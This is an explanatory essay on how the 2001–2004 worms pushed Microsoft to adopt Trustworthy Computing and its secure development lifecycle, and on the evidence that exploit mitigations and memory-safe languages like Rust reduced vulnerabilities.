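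The most specific threat came from Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on what technology to buy. In September 2001 its analyst John Pescatore recommended that businesses hit by both Code Red and Nimda immediately look into replacing IIS with a rival such as Apache or iPlanet. eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* notes that the firm seldom told clients to avoid a particular product. Microsoft called the recommendation extreme. It said IIS was as secure as competing software and Nimda had not hurt customers who had installed all the patches, but the point about patches was a weak defence because so few people installed them.

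Large customers were already reconsidering. In late September and early October, the Windows division held conference calls with important customers around the world and announced a programme to help administrators secure their systems. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC who was surprised that Microsoft was only now "hearing" these customers, because they had been complaining loudly for quite some time. Their complaints had achieved little while they posed no credible threat to leave.

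It is harder to say how much competition from Linux mattered. Apache was free and often ran on Linux, so a company that gave up IIS might also give up Windows on its servers, though Windows had no serious rival on the desktop. Even before Code Red, one small insurer, J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers, had decided to charge IIS users up to 15 percent more. But its surveys of more than 400 companies suggested that part of the difference was due to staff, since administrators of open-source systems tended to be better trained and stayed longer in their jobs. Chubb, a much larger insurer, was still willing to cover IIS users with good security practices.

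### The dispute over publishing flaws

Outside researchers added to the pressure by publishing the flaws they found. Many posted full details to Bugtraq, a mailing list that Aleph One moderated for several years. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that vendors ignored private reports and that administrators needed the details to protect themselves. In October 2001 Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, condemned the practice as "information anarchy" and argued that it had helped people write recent worms.

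Culp had a point. The security company eEye published its discovery of the IIS flaw less than a month before Code Red exploited it. Slammer's author used demonstration code by Litchfield, and Blaster's author copied an attack program that a researcher had posted to another mailing list 16 days earlier. The ready-made code clearly saved both authors work.

Keeping the details secret didn't give defenders much time, however. When Microsoft announced the flaw that Blaster later exploited, it withheld the technical details. According to Errata Security (2013), a team of specialists worked them out within an hour, by two independent methods, and had a rough working attack about three hours later. Less skilled attackers would have needed longer, so secrecy may have some value, but it couldn't replace a fix.

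Publication also helped the people inside Microsoft who wanted flaws fixed. Another excuse on the response centre's list was that nobody else would find a flaw, and no one could argue that once the flaw had been described publicly. Budd recalls that the centre's staff sometimes agreed more with outside researchers than with their own colleagues.

### From a book to a company-wide memo

Some Microsoft employees had started reforms before Code Red. In the Secure Windows Initiative, two or three people were supposed to review all the code in Windows and report the security bugs they found. Lipner calls this "a completely naive approach", and the group turned to training developers instead. In July, while Code Red was spreading, Cherry (2001) reported in *Secure Windows Initiative to Tackle Security Vulnerabilities* that Microsoft was reforming how it developed and tested software.

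Michael Howard, who worked on this initiative, tells the story in a collection of memories that Microsoft published for the memo's 20th anniversary. Development teams kept asking him and his colleague David LeBlanc the same questions, so they wrote *Writing Secure Code* to answer the basic ones. The book drew on their experience of Code Red and Nimda. The worms also led Microsoft's compiler team to consider adding defences to programs automatically. In October the security team for .NET, Microsoft's new platform for building programs and web services, asked Howard to look at some bugs it had found. The bugs were serious enough that the .NET group paused development, trained all its engineers and searched for more.

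Craig Mundie, a chief technology officer who reported to Gates, was meanwhile preparing a plan for the whole company. Mundie's *Speech Transcript*, from a talk in late 2002, dates the decision to hold a conference on trusted computing to May 2001, before Code Red, Nimda and the September 11 attacks. The three-day conference began on 6 November with more than 150 leaders from government, business, universities and advocacy groups, according to Microsoft (2001).

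These efforts came together in December. Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and gave him a copy of the book. The following Monday, Gates emailed to say he had read it and loved it. A few days later, Mundie told Gates he wanted the company to focus on security, privacy, reliability and business practices, and Gates agreed. Howard's account gives his own book a large role, but Lipner also remembers Mundie's group and the Windows security staff working in parallel towards the same end. Just before Christmas, Microsoft fixed a flaw that eEye had found in the newly released Windows XP, which a worm could have used.

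### What Gates ordered

Gates sent the memo, titled "Trustworthy computing", to all full-time employees on 15 January 2002. He told developers to choose security when they had to decide between adding a feature and resolving a security problem. eWeek's *Microsofts About-Face* reported that he also wanted products to emphasize security "right out of the box", which amounts to a demand for safer defaults. The new principles applied at every stage of development and to every kind of software, from operating systems to web services, according to the text in Security Boulevard's *How Bill Gates Saved Microsoft 20 Years Ago* (2021). Gates wanted computing to be as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone.

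Outsiders had reason to doubt this. Fisher (2002) pointed out in *Gates* that Microsoft had announced two security initiatives in the previous year and always returned to making its products easier to use. The Register ridiculed Gates for citing a change to the email program Outlook as a success, because Microsoft had made it only after years of public humiliation. In Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack called trustworthiness a worthy goal but said Microsoft would have to earn trust.

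Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought the new initiative was more likely to succeed than its predecessors, partly because it came from the company's top executive. Later events support that judgement. Budd says the memo ended the resistance from product teams, and within weeks Microsoft had stopped work on Windows to train its developers and look for flaws.

### What moved Gates?

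Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* credits Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", an earlier email virus, with leading Gates to write the memo. Such accounts were written ten or more years later, and they leave out the work that began before Code Red. The worms can't have created the wish for reform, because a handful of people were pursuing it before the summer of 2001, against their colleagues' resistance. But six months later the chairman had made it the company's highest priority, and the worms are the best explanation for that change in scale.

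The worms mattered to Microsoft largely because customers might leave. Besides its advice on existing web servers, Gartner recommended holding off on .NET products that relied on IIS until Microsoft had completely rewritten that server, according to The Register (2001). Microsoft was about to launch .NET and had invested heavily in it. In the memo, Gates told employees that making .NET trustworthy was more important than any other part of their work, because otherwise people would be unwilling or unable to use the rest. Gates wrote this at the time, to staff, so it is better evidence of motive than later recollections. It is still imperfect evidence, because a memo to tens of thousands of people was likely to leak, and Budd concedes that it also served to blunt public criticism.

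The September 11 attacks probably contributed. *Trustworthy Computing Ten Years On* (2012) lists them among the events that formed the background to Gates's plan. Mundie told Microsoft's press service that the attacks had shown that security breaches could kill people, and that security and availability had become top concerns for customers' heads of IT. Nimda appeared only a week after the attacks, so we can't use timing to separate the two influences. But all American software companies experienced the same national mood, and ten years later Budd, who is hardly neutral, still regarded Microsoft as the only major company in the industry to have made security a central ideal. A shock that affected everyone doesn't explain well why one company reversed course, whereas the worms and Gartner's advice were directed specifically at Microsoft's products.

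Howard, Lipner and Mundie probably had most influence on the form of Microsoft's response. Without them, it might have settled for more programmes like its October 2001 one, which mainly helped customers secure products they had already bought.

Slammer, Blaster and Sasser came too late to explain the memo, but they kept Microsoft under pressure to improve security. Gates marked the memo's first anniversary with another company-wide email on 23 January 2003, and Slammer struck two days later. Tim Rains, who had just joined the incident response group, told Lemos that Blaster was the worm that "really galvanized the entire company". Programmers stopped writing code and went to call centres to help customers. Two months later, Microsoft decided to devote its next major update of Windows XP to security. It had also learned to react faster. When Sasser appeared, the response centre published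 instructions for protection and removal within three hours, according to eWeek's *Sasser*.

### Why 2001 worked and 1988 didn't

The Morris worm hit a network that the public barely used. It mainly connected universities and research laboratories, which were a small part of the computer market. By 2001, a worm could disrupt ordinary businesses and make the evening news, and most of the attacked machines ran Microsoft software. Budd estimates that Microsoft's security teams were responsible for protecting about 90 percent of the people on the internet. Geer and colleagues blamed Microsoft's dominance for letting one worm strike most of the world's computers, but it also let one executive order improvements for nearly all of them.

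Microsoft's dominance on the desktop would have given it little reason to act, since users had no real alternative. It was more vulnerable in the server market, where Apache was an established competitor and Microsoft still had to win customers for .NET. If Microsoft had sold only desktop Windows, the same worms might have led to little more than better patches.

Engineers also already knew how to do what Gates ordered. They understood how to prevent buffer overflows, and they could switch off services that most users didn't need. *Writing Secure Code* explained the basics, and the .NET group had just shown that a team could stop development, learn those basics and find serious bugs. Without known remedies, Microsoft could have promised improvement under the same pressure but not delivered much.

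Two episodes are too few to show that all of these conditions were necessary. OpenBSD's developers adopted safe defaults without a dominant market position or a disaster of their own, so a shock isn't always needed where the people in charge already care about security. Marc Maiffret of eEye was more pessimistic about commercial vendors, telling Lemos that technology companies improve security only "when they have enough black eyes". Budd worried in 2012 that because the market had since split among many companies, no single memo could do as much good again, and each of the other companies would need its own.

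## What did secure development change, and did it work?

In January 2002, Gates told Microsoft's developers in a memo to put security first, but most of them had never learned to find security flaws. Over the next two and a half years, the company turned the order into a mandatory routine for its product teams. It also switched off features and added barriers so the flaws developers missed would do less harm. The routine and the barriers should be judged separately, because a firewall can keep attackers from reaching a flaw that every reviewer missed.

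### Two months without new features

The Windows division drew up its plan in December 2001 and modelled it on the .NET group's pause. According to Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, about four trainers taught 8,500 people to write secure code in the last week of January. From 1 February until the end of March, everyone who contributed to Windows worked only on security. They reviewed code, attacked their own programs and looked for features that could run with fewer rights or not at all. Every file in Windows needed sign-off from an individual developer. Sample code for outside programmers got top priority, because they tend to change it as little as possible and would have copied its flaws.

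Lipner later told Infosecurity Magazine that the halt was chaotic and that the organisers were only "one step ahead of the developers". He thinks one of their biggest mistakes was trying to turn everyone into a penetration tester, because most developers aren't good at finding weaknesses by trying to break in.

Microsoft had expected the halt to last 30 days. It lasted nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. Microsoft later said it had spent over $200 million training more than 13,000 employees and reviewing Windows Server 2003. Teams for other products, including SQL Server, Exchange and Office, held their own one- to two-month pauses before the end of July.

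### The steps of the SDL

The halt came late in the development of Windows Server 2003, when changing a design was expensive. Lipner's group wanted to spread the same work over the whole life of a product. In 2004 the group presented the idea to Microsoft's leaders, and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, ended the discussion early and approved it. The resulting secure development lifecycle (SDL), which required security steps at each stage of making software, took effect on 1 July 2004. It applied to about 90 percent of Microsoft's products, according to Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. Exceptions included games for very young children.

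*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes each step of the SDL. Training comes first, because new graduates rarely know how to write secure software. Even those who have taken a security course are more likely to have studied encryption than buffer overflows. Microsoft requires all engineers whose software falls under the SDL to take a refresher every year.

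When a team starts planning a product, a central security group assigns it an adviser, who stays with the product until release. The team then lists the parts of its design that outsiders can reach and draws up threat models. For each component, it identifies what needs protection, how someone could get at it, what could go wrong and how likely that is, then chooses countermeasures. For example, a hypothetical program that shares a user's photos over a network has to protect the user's other files, and strangers can reach it by requesting a photo. A stranger might send an overlong file name to overflow a buffer, or ask for a file outside the photo folder. The team could check the length of every name, refuse requests for other folders, and run the program under an account that can't open other files. The last measure helps even if a programmer gets one of the checks wrong.

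While writing code, developers follow rules such as using safer functions for copying text. They also run static analysis, in which a tool searches the source code for suspicious patterns without running the program. Testers use fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, such as picture files with the wrong size recorded in them, to see what makes it fail. Trained colleagues also read the code, because the tools miss some errors.

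Once the product is functionally complete, the team holds a "security push", a smaller version of the 2002 halt, mainly to check code inherited from earlier versions. In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, Howard calls the age of code the best indicator of how many flaws it is likely to contain, better than length or complexity. Programmers wrote old code when there were fewer threats, and most of them knew little about security.

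Finally, the central group reviews the product itself, two to six months before it is finished. The reviewers re-examine bugs that the team dismissed as harmless, test the product against attacks newly reported for similar software and, for major versions, try to break in. Software under the SDL can't ship without this review, but Lipner and Howard call it "not simply a pass/fail exercise". The reviewers also tell top management how well the product is likely to withstand attack. If they find a pattern of flaws, the team is supposed to return to the step that should have caught them and fix the cause.

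So the reviewers could stop a release only if executives backed them, which they did at least sometimes. Howard told Network World that Microsoft had delayed products such as Windows Server 2003 for nine months because of security issues.

It is hard to say which steps mattered most. Lipner and Howard report that the central group ranked threat modelling first, but they admit this was an opinion, and flaws that designers avoid never show up in bug counts. Two years later Howard answered "everything", reasoning that Microsoft would have cut any step that proved useless. Neither answer rests on an experiment in which comparable teams left out different steps.

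### The flaw that survived

In July 2003, less than three months after releasing Windows Server 2003, Microsoft announced the flaw that the Blaster worm would soon exploit. It was a buffer overflow in RPC, the part of Windows that lets a program on one computer run code on another. According to Microsoft (2003), the flaw was critical in every affected version from Windows NT 4.0 to Server 2003, and the vulnerable service was on by default in all versions of Windows.

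Microsoft should have caught the flaw during the 2002 halt, because it was of the best-known type and was in old code that strangers could reach over a network. eWeek's *Critical flaw leaves Windows Server 2003 vulnerable* quotes a Microsoft director, Jeff Jones, who called the failure to find it "a process issue" and said the company was updating its scanning tool to detect such errors. In September Microsoft had to fix two more buffer overflows in RPC. The full SDL also missed flaws, including one in the code for animated mouse cursors that got into Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007. Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista* quotes Howard's admission that the SDL will never be perfect.

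### Switching things off

Microsoft's engineers changed the defaults because they assumed that some flaws would remain. In Windows Server 2003, more than 20 services were off by default or ran with reduced rights, according to Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Delivers Higher Level of Security Without Compromising Functionality* (2003). One of them was IIS, the web server that Code Red had attacked, so office workers would no longer run a web server without knowing it. If an administrator installed IIS, it served only static pages until someone enabled more features, according to Microsoft's *Security Improvements*.

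These defaults reached customers slowly. Microsoft's *Default settings for services* says they applied only to new installations, and upgraded servers kept their old settings. MCPmag's *Viewpoint*, published at the launch in April 2003, predicted that the new generation of server systems would take several years to make up even half of those in use, and that PCs would take longer.

For PCs, the main change came in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update to a system many people already had. Windows XP already contained a firewall that could have kept Blaster's traffic out, but it was normally off. Service Pack 2 turned it on (Andersen and Abella, 2004, *Changes to Functionality in Windows XP Service Pack 2*). The firewall rejects incoming connections unless the user or an administrator has allowed them, so it protects even services with undiscovered flaws. Microsoft also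 disabled two little-used messaging services. It moved most of the service Blaster had attacked to an account with fewer rights, so an attacker who took it over could do less (Andersen and Abella, 2004, *Part 2*).

These changes broke existing programs. *Windows XP SP2's Trail of Broken Apps* (Bekker, 2004) reports that Microsoft listed 47 programs that stopped working, including its own SQL Server and Visual Studio .NET, and another 38 that behaved differently. Microsoft had spent nine months helping other software companies prepare, but a manager said some programs would inevitably break because the company was unwilling to compromise on security. It had been far more accommodating towards the badly behaved installers of 1995. eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* observed that Microsoft would have made most of the changes long before if they had caused no problems. Microsoft already had the knowledge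 to make them, but it was now prepared to impose more inconvenience.

Another weakness was that many users never installed the patches. With automatic updates, a user decides once and then receives every later patch. Service Pack 2 pressed users to turn them on. According to CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006), Microsoft's malware removal tool, which arrived through the same channel, was running on 270 million computers by March 2006.

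Automatic delivery also requires customers to trust the vendor's patches, which wasn't always easy. Microsoft admitted in the week it launched Windows Server 2003 that a critical patch from earlier that month caused problems on Windows XP and needed replacing. From late 2003 it released most patches on a fixed day each month, so administrators could plan time for testing.

### Making flaws harder to exploit

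An exploit mitigation leaves a bug in place but makes it harder to use in an attack. Each main mitigation interferes with a different step of the buffer overflow described earlier.

A stack check protects the return address. The compiler, which turns source code into machine code, makes each vulnerable function place a random number between its buffer and the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address has to overwrite this number first. Before the function returns, it compares the number with a saved copy and stops the program if they differ. An attacker can still crash the program but can no longer control it this way. The check doesn't detect an overflow in another area of memory, and an attacker who can first read the random number can write it back.

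Microsoft compiled Windows Server 2003 with this stack check. Blaster infected Windows 2000 and XP but not Server 2003, although all three contained the flaw it exploited. The stack check is the likely reason. If so, a compiler setting protected Server 2003 from a flaw that two months of review had missed.

Non-executable memory works at the next stage. The processor marks data-only areas of memory and won't run instructions from them, so an attacker can't send machine code disguised as a name and have it run. Attackers responded with return-oriented programming, which strings together short pieces of code that the program already contains. InternetNews' *Microsoft* reported that the protection could also cause legitimate programs that write new code into memory and then run it to fail, unless they explicitly marked that memory as executable.

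Address randomisation makes it harder for attackers to reuse existing code, because they no longer know where that code is. Suppose Windows loads a component at one of 256 addresses, chosen at random each time the computer restarts. A blind guess then has a 1 in 256 chance of success, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. This would divide a worm's initial rate of new infections per machine, *K*, by 256. Code Red's infections would have doubled about every four days instead of every 23 minutes, giving owners far more time to patch. The protection fails if another flaw reveals an address.

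Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) points out that ordinary developers could get such protections by compiling their programs with a few extra settings. The SDL needed trained people at every step, whereas a mitigation could protect code written by people who knew nothing about security. Many bugs remain exploitable despite these measures, which is part of the case for memory-safe languages such as Rust.

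### Did the number of flaws fall?

In early 2004 Microsoft compared the security bulletins it had issued for its products before and after the new measures. A bulletin announces a patch and rates the severity of the problem. These are the figures Microsoft gave:

| Product | Bulletins before | Bulletins after | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 (only "critical" or "important") | 40 | 9 | First 320 days after each release |
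| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 |

The fall for Windows is 78 percent. Critics objected that Microsoft had changed its severity ratings in the meantime, adding "important" between "critical" and "moderate". Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* replied that staff had re-rated the old Windows 2000 bulletins by the new rules. That answers the objection about different scales, but Microsoft's staff were measuring their own company's progress.

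Ratings also depend on defaults. eWeek reported that Microsoft rated the first three flaws in Windows Server 2003 as only moderate because they didn't affect the default configuration. The comparison left out such flaws even though the faulty code was still there. That is reasonable for measuring the danger to a customer who keeps the default settings, but it means the drop from 40 to 9 doesn't show how much the code improved.

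Bulletins are a crude unit because one can cover several flaws. A bulletin in April 2003 covered four in Internet Explorer, and the September bulletin on RPC covered three. The count leaves out flaws that Microsoft fixed before release and flaws that nobody reported. Windows Server 2003 also benefited from sharing old code with Windows 2000, in which outsiders had spent three years finding flaws for Microsoft to fix. The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons have a similar problem, since people may find the easiest flaws in a product first. But if more people were looking for flaws in 2003 than in 2000, the figures understate the improvement.

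Naraine gives a later count of 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61 percent. Lipner and Howard write that their comparison covers a year after each release. If both counts used the same rules, Windows Server 2003 would have needed 15 more serious bulletins in about six weeks, so the counts probably differ in the period they cover or the bulletins they include. Both show an improvement, but its size is uncertain. Lipner and Howard call it "premature" to make conclusive claims. Microsoft later conceded that people may debate the merits of vulnerability counts, but called them the only concrete metric available.

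The record of IIS is more persuasive, because attackers had already shown what they could do with the old version. The new version needed one bulletin in its first two years, for a component that was not installed by default. An outside security researcher, Dan Kaminsky, also fuzzed several versions of Office. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* reports 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and 7 potential ones in Office 2010, though Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that the first number was almost a hundred. The Office team had already had its security pause in 2002, so the drop probably owes more to the later SDL, which increasingly emphasized fuzzing. Heavy fuzzing by a vendor naturally improves its results in a fuzzing test, but it also leaves less for attackers with fuzzers to find.

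### Why did the mass worms stop?

In May 2005, Fry Wilson wrote in *Sasser worm anniversary MSRC learnings* that Microsoft had gone a year without a major network worm. Service Pack 2 may deserve some of the credit, because its firewall blocked the kind of unrequested connection that Blaster and Sasser relied on. CRN reported that Service Pack 2 accounted for 3 percent of clean-ups by Microsoft's removal tool and the two older versions of Windows XP for 63 percent, after Microsoft adjusted for how often the tool ran on each version of Windows. Matt Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's report, declined to give the service pack all the credit, because people who install updates are also less likely to open dangerous attachments.

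Home routers probably helped as well. A router lets several computers share one internet address, and it normally drops unrequested connections because it has no instructions about which computer should receive them. As more households bought routers, fewer PCs were directly reachable from the internet. Internet providers and companies also blocked the connections that worms used. Such filtering already existed in 2003, but it didn't stop Blaster from infecting millions of computers, even though Microsoft said in a bulletin that most firewalls blocked the worm's route by default. A firewall at the edge of a company's network does little to stop a worm once someone brings in an infected laptop.

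Attackers' aims changed too. Criminals who control other people's computers to send spam or steal passwords don't want the owners to notice, so a worm that crashes PCs and makes the news doesn't suit them. Of the 5.7 million computers that Microsoft's tool had cleaned by March 2006, 62 percent had a program that gave an outsider secret access. eWeek's *Microsoft Sounds Malware Alarm* reported that some attackers hid such programs with rootkits, which conceal other software from the owner and antivirus products. Writing a disruptive worm had also become riskier, because the police arrested Sasser's author a week after the attack.

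The Zotob worm of August 2005 helps to separate these explanations. It used a Windows flaw that a stranger could exploit over the network on Windows 2000 but not on XP with Service Pack 2, and it mainly hit organisations that still ran Windows 2000. Both systems faced the same criminals, police and internet providers, so these can't explain why one was hit harder. The new defaults and restrictions made some worms fail, but they couldn't prevent every worm. In late 2008 Conficker began to spread through another buffer overflow in a Windows service. It infected millions of computers, although Microsoft had already released a patch.

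A change in criminals' aims better explains why so many infections continued without anyone noticing an outbreak. Home routers may have protected more households than either, but their share is a guess without data comparing similar PCs with and without a router. Microsoft had also become faster at limiting the damage. According to Fry Wilson, recovery took 38 days after Blaster and 5 after Sasser.

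### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread to hundreds of thousands of Windows computers in about 150 countries, encrypting their files for ransom. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The worm used EternalBlue, an attack program leaked from the US National Security Agency that exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network.

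Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier. Most home users with automatic updates had it, but many organisations delay patches to test them, or run equipment they are afraid to restart. Most victims used Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Microsoft had stopped issuing free patches for Windows XP in 2014 and made an exception only after the outbreak had begun.

The flaw was in the first version of the file-sharing protocol, which dated from the 1980s. Microsoft had long offered better versions but left the old one on so that older devices would still work. That autumn, it stopped including the old version in most new installations of Windows 10. Howard had recommended this approach to outdated features ten years earlier, first disabling them by default and then removing them. Many office networks also let computers connect freely to one another for file sharing, so the firewall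 that protected a PC from the internet did not block an infected machine on the same network.

### The relapse

When Microsoft began running software for customers in the cloud, it became responsible for operating that software safely as well as writing it. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents, published its findings on a 2023 break-in at Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge proof that they were legitimate users, and got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. The State Department discovered the intrusion, and Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

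The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It reminded the company of Gates's memo and recommended that its leaders consider prioritizing security over new cloud features until they had made substantial improvements. The break-in resulted from poor key management and detection at a company that had stopped treating security as its first priority. Fuzzing or a stack check could not have prevented this kind of failure.

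Other critics had said much the same. Help Net Security's *From Windows 9x to 11* cites Amit Yoran, the head of the security company Tenable, who accused Microsoft of "negligent cybersecurity practices". The article's interviewee replied that Microsoft was acting in its shareholders' interest, and that a society that wanted something else could use laws and fines. The interviewee also thought it hard to name a vendor that did better under the same constraints. This fits Anderson's argument about incentives, since the worms had made insecurity expensive for Microsoft and part of that pressure faded when they did.

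Microsoft announced a Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had done, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security. Later that month it presented Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots, and planned to turn it on by default on new PCs that supported it. Outside researchers showed that malware could easily read the stored data, a problem that Microsoft's own process should have prevented. Microsoft then made Recall optional and strengthened its protections.

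In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations' SharePoint servers, which store shared documents, after Microsoft's first patches for the flaws proved incomplete. The review board could not investigate because the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed its members that January. Anyone judging the new initiative in 2026 therefore has to rely largely on Microsoft's own progress reports and on the attacks that become public, much as people judging its bulletin counts did in 2004.

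## What did memory-safe languages remove that careful coding could not?

Fifteen years after Microsoft made its secure development lifecycle mandatory, memory errors still made up about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it fixed that had an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws (Microsoft, *A proactive approach to more secure code*, 2019). Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) reports that the share had hardly changed for over a decade, despite code review, training and static analysis.

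Google's Chrome browser had almost the same proportion. Chromium's *Memory safety*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, covers 912 serious security bugs since 2015. Around 70 percent were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

Secure development may still have reduced memory errors, since the share stays at 70 percent if a company halves both its memory errors and its other flaws. But the constant share suggests that training and testing reduced memory errors no faster than other flaws, although buffer overflows had been notorious since the worms. Microsoft thought the problem was getting worse as its code base grew.

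### Why careful programmers kept making these errors

In the simplest buffer overflow, a programmer forgets to check the length of the input. Many later errors were harder to see. In an example Microsoft gives from its Edge browser, the code correctly checked a position within a piece of text, but the next step could change the text's length. If it did, the code still copied data using the old position and wrote outside the buffer. Moving the check closer to the copy fixes the bug, but a programmer who later rearranges the code could bring it back.

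Use-after-free bugs are harder still. Suppose a program stores the address of a block of memory in two places, then frees the block through one of them. The system may give the block to another part of the program, which fills it with data an attacker sent over the network. If the program then uses the second copy of the address, it treats the attacker's data as its own.

In rough outline, another Edge bug arose because the browser kept the address of a buffer that belonged to a web page's script while it converted a value to a number. The conversion could run more of the page's script, which could release the buffer. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to know that converting a number can run an attacker's code. Microsoft considers it nearly impossible to prove that a program as complex as a browser contains no such error.

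The available tools took developers a lot of work to use. Some static analysis tools took a month or two to learn, and large-scale fuzzing produced "haystacks of crashes" that someone had to sort through. C++ has a feature called span that checks whether an access stays within a buffer, but programmers have to choose to use it. In that sense C++ is insecure by default, because a programmer who takes no special precautions gets unchecked access to memory.

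Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, looked for an effect of modern fuzzing tools, which open-source projects widely adopted around 2016. They expected memory errors in Linux to survive for less time than other flaws once the tools had cleared out the oldest ones, but they saw no noticeable difference. This result is about how long flaws survive, so fuzzing may still have helped developers find more of them.

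Chrome's developers had always assumed that memory errors would remain, and used sandboxes to contain them. Each sandbox needs its own process (a separately running program), and on a phone, extra processes force the system to close other apps and browser tabs more often. Chromium's developers reported that this overhead was already preventing them from shipping some features. They concluded that removing bugs at the source had become more practical than containing them.

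### How Rust rejects a dangerous program

Most memory-safe languages, including Java and C#, use a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and releases memory the program can no longer reach. Programmers don't release memory themselves, so they can't release it too early. But the collector uses time and memory, and it may interrupt the program at a bad moment.

Rust, which began at Mozilla, has no garbage collector. Its compiler instead enforces rules of "ownership" and "borrowing" before the program runs, as Google explains in a post on file sharing between phones. Each piece of data has one owner, and its memory is released when the owner goes away. Other parts of the program can borrow the data through a reference, but can't use that reference after the data is released. While a read-only reference is in use, nothing can change the data.

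This short piece of Rust breaks the rules:

```
let message = String::from("Meet at noon");
let shortcut = &message;
drop(message);
println!("{}", shortcut);
```

The first line creates a text owned by `message`. The second lets `shortcut` borrow it. The third releases the memory, and the fourth tries to print the text through `shortcut`. The compiler reports an error and refuses to build the program, because the third line gives up `message` while `shortcut` is still borrowing it. If the programmer deletes the last line or swaps the last two, the code compiles, because nothing uses the memory after its release. A C compiler accepts the equivalent of all four lines, at most with a warning.

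The rule against changing borrowed data covers cases like the Edge bugs, where one part of the browser altered or released something that another part was about to use. It also prevents data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and at least one changes it. Microsoft describes one in its software for virtual machines (simulated computers that share one real machine). A virtual machine could make the host write outside a buffer by sending a message while the host was still processing others.

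Buffer overflows need a different check, made while the program runs, because the compiler can't know how long the input will be. Rust compares each position with the size of the buffer and stops the program before it writes outside the buffer. An attacker may still be able to crash the program this way but can't take it over. The stack check in Windows Server 2003 acts only after an overflow has happened.

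Google investigated whether it could add Rust's kind of checking to C++, and concluded that the language "just isn't designed that way" (Google, 2021). The remaining options were to make C++ safer but slower or to use another language, and the Chrome team experimented with both.

### What "unsafe" code permits

The compiler cannot check some necessary operations. An operating system has to control hardware directly, and new Rust code often has to call old C code. Rust allows these operations in blocks that the programmer marks `unsafe`. About 4 percent of the Rust code in Android, Google's phone operating system, is in such blocks (Vander Stoep 2025, *Rust in Android*).

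An unsafe block permits a few extra operations, such as following an address that the compiler hasn't checked, and leaves most other checks in place. A Rust program is therefore memory-safe only if its unsafe blocks, and any C code they call, are correct. Reviewers can find the risky parts by searching for the word "unsafe", whereas in C almost any line that handles memory could be at fault.

Google's data suggest that unsafe Rust is no more error-prone than C, contrary to what some critics have suspected. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, of which about 4 percent, or 200,000 lines, are unsafe. At Google's historical rate for C and C++, those lines alone would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google had found one.

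That one was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading image files, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's default memory manager, Scudo, would have made it impossible to exploit. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that no program may touch, so the overflow would have caused a crash. But Google does not yet require other phone makers to use Scudo. The case is a good argument for keeping exploit mitigations even in a system written largely in Rust.

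Rust also does nothing about errors of logic. A memory-safe program can still show one customer's bank statement to another.

### Google's figures for Android

Google's Android team began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, when memory errors made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. The share was down to 24 percent by 2024 (Google, 2024) and fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. Vander Stoep published the 2025 figure in November, but Google already knew of most of the flaws it would patch by the end of the year.

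Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. A rollback means that developers undo a change after it causes trouble.

| Measure | Rust compared with C and C++ |
|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2, against about 1,000 |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | About four times fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25 percent less |
| Revisions before approval, for changes of similar size | About 20 percent fewer |

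The falling share of memory errors is solid evidence of improvement because their number fell too. Google expected 36 for all of 2024, and the total had dropped steadily apart from a slight rise in 2023. Rust doesn't account for the whole decline, since Android's developers also write a lot of new code in Java and Kotlin, and Google worked on making its old code safer at the same time.

The estimate of 0.2 rests on a single near-miss in 5 million lines. With only one event, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even at the top of that range, Rust's rate of memory errors would be about 900 times lower than Google's figure for C and C++.

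The code's age is a more serious problem. Researchers and attackers have had decades to search the C and C++ code but only a few years to search the Rust code, so more flaws probably remain hidden in the Rust code. But even if they had found only a tenth of the Rust flaws, the true figure would be 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than the 1,000 for C and C++.

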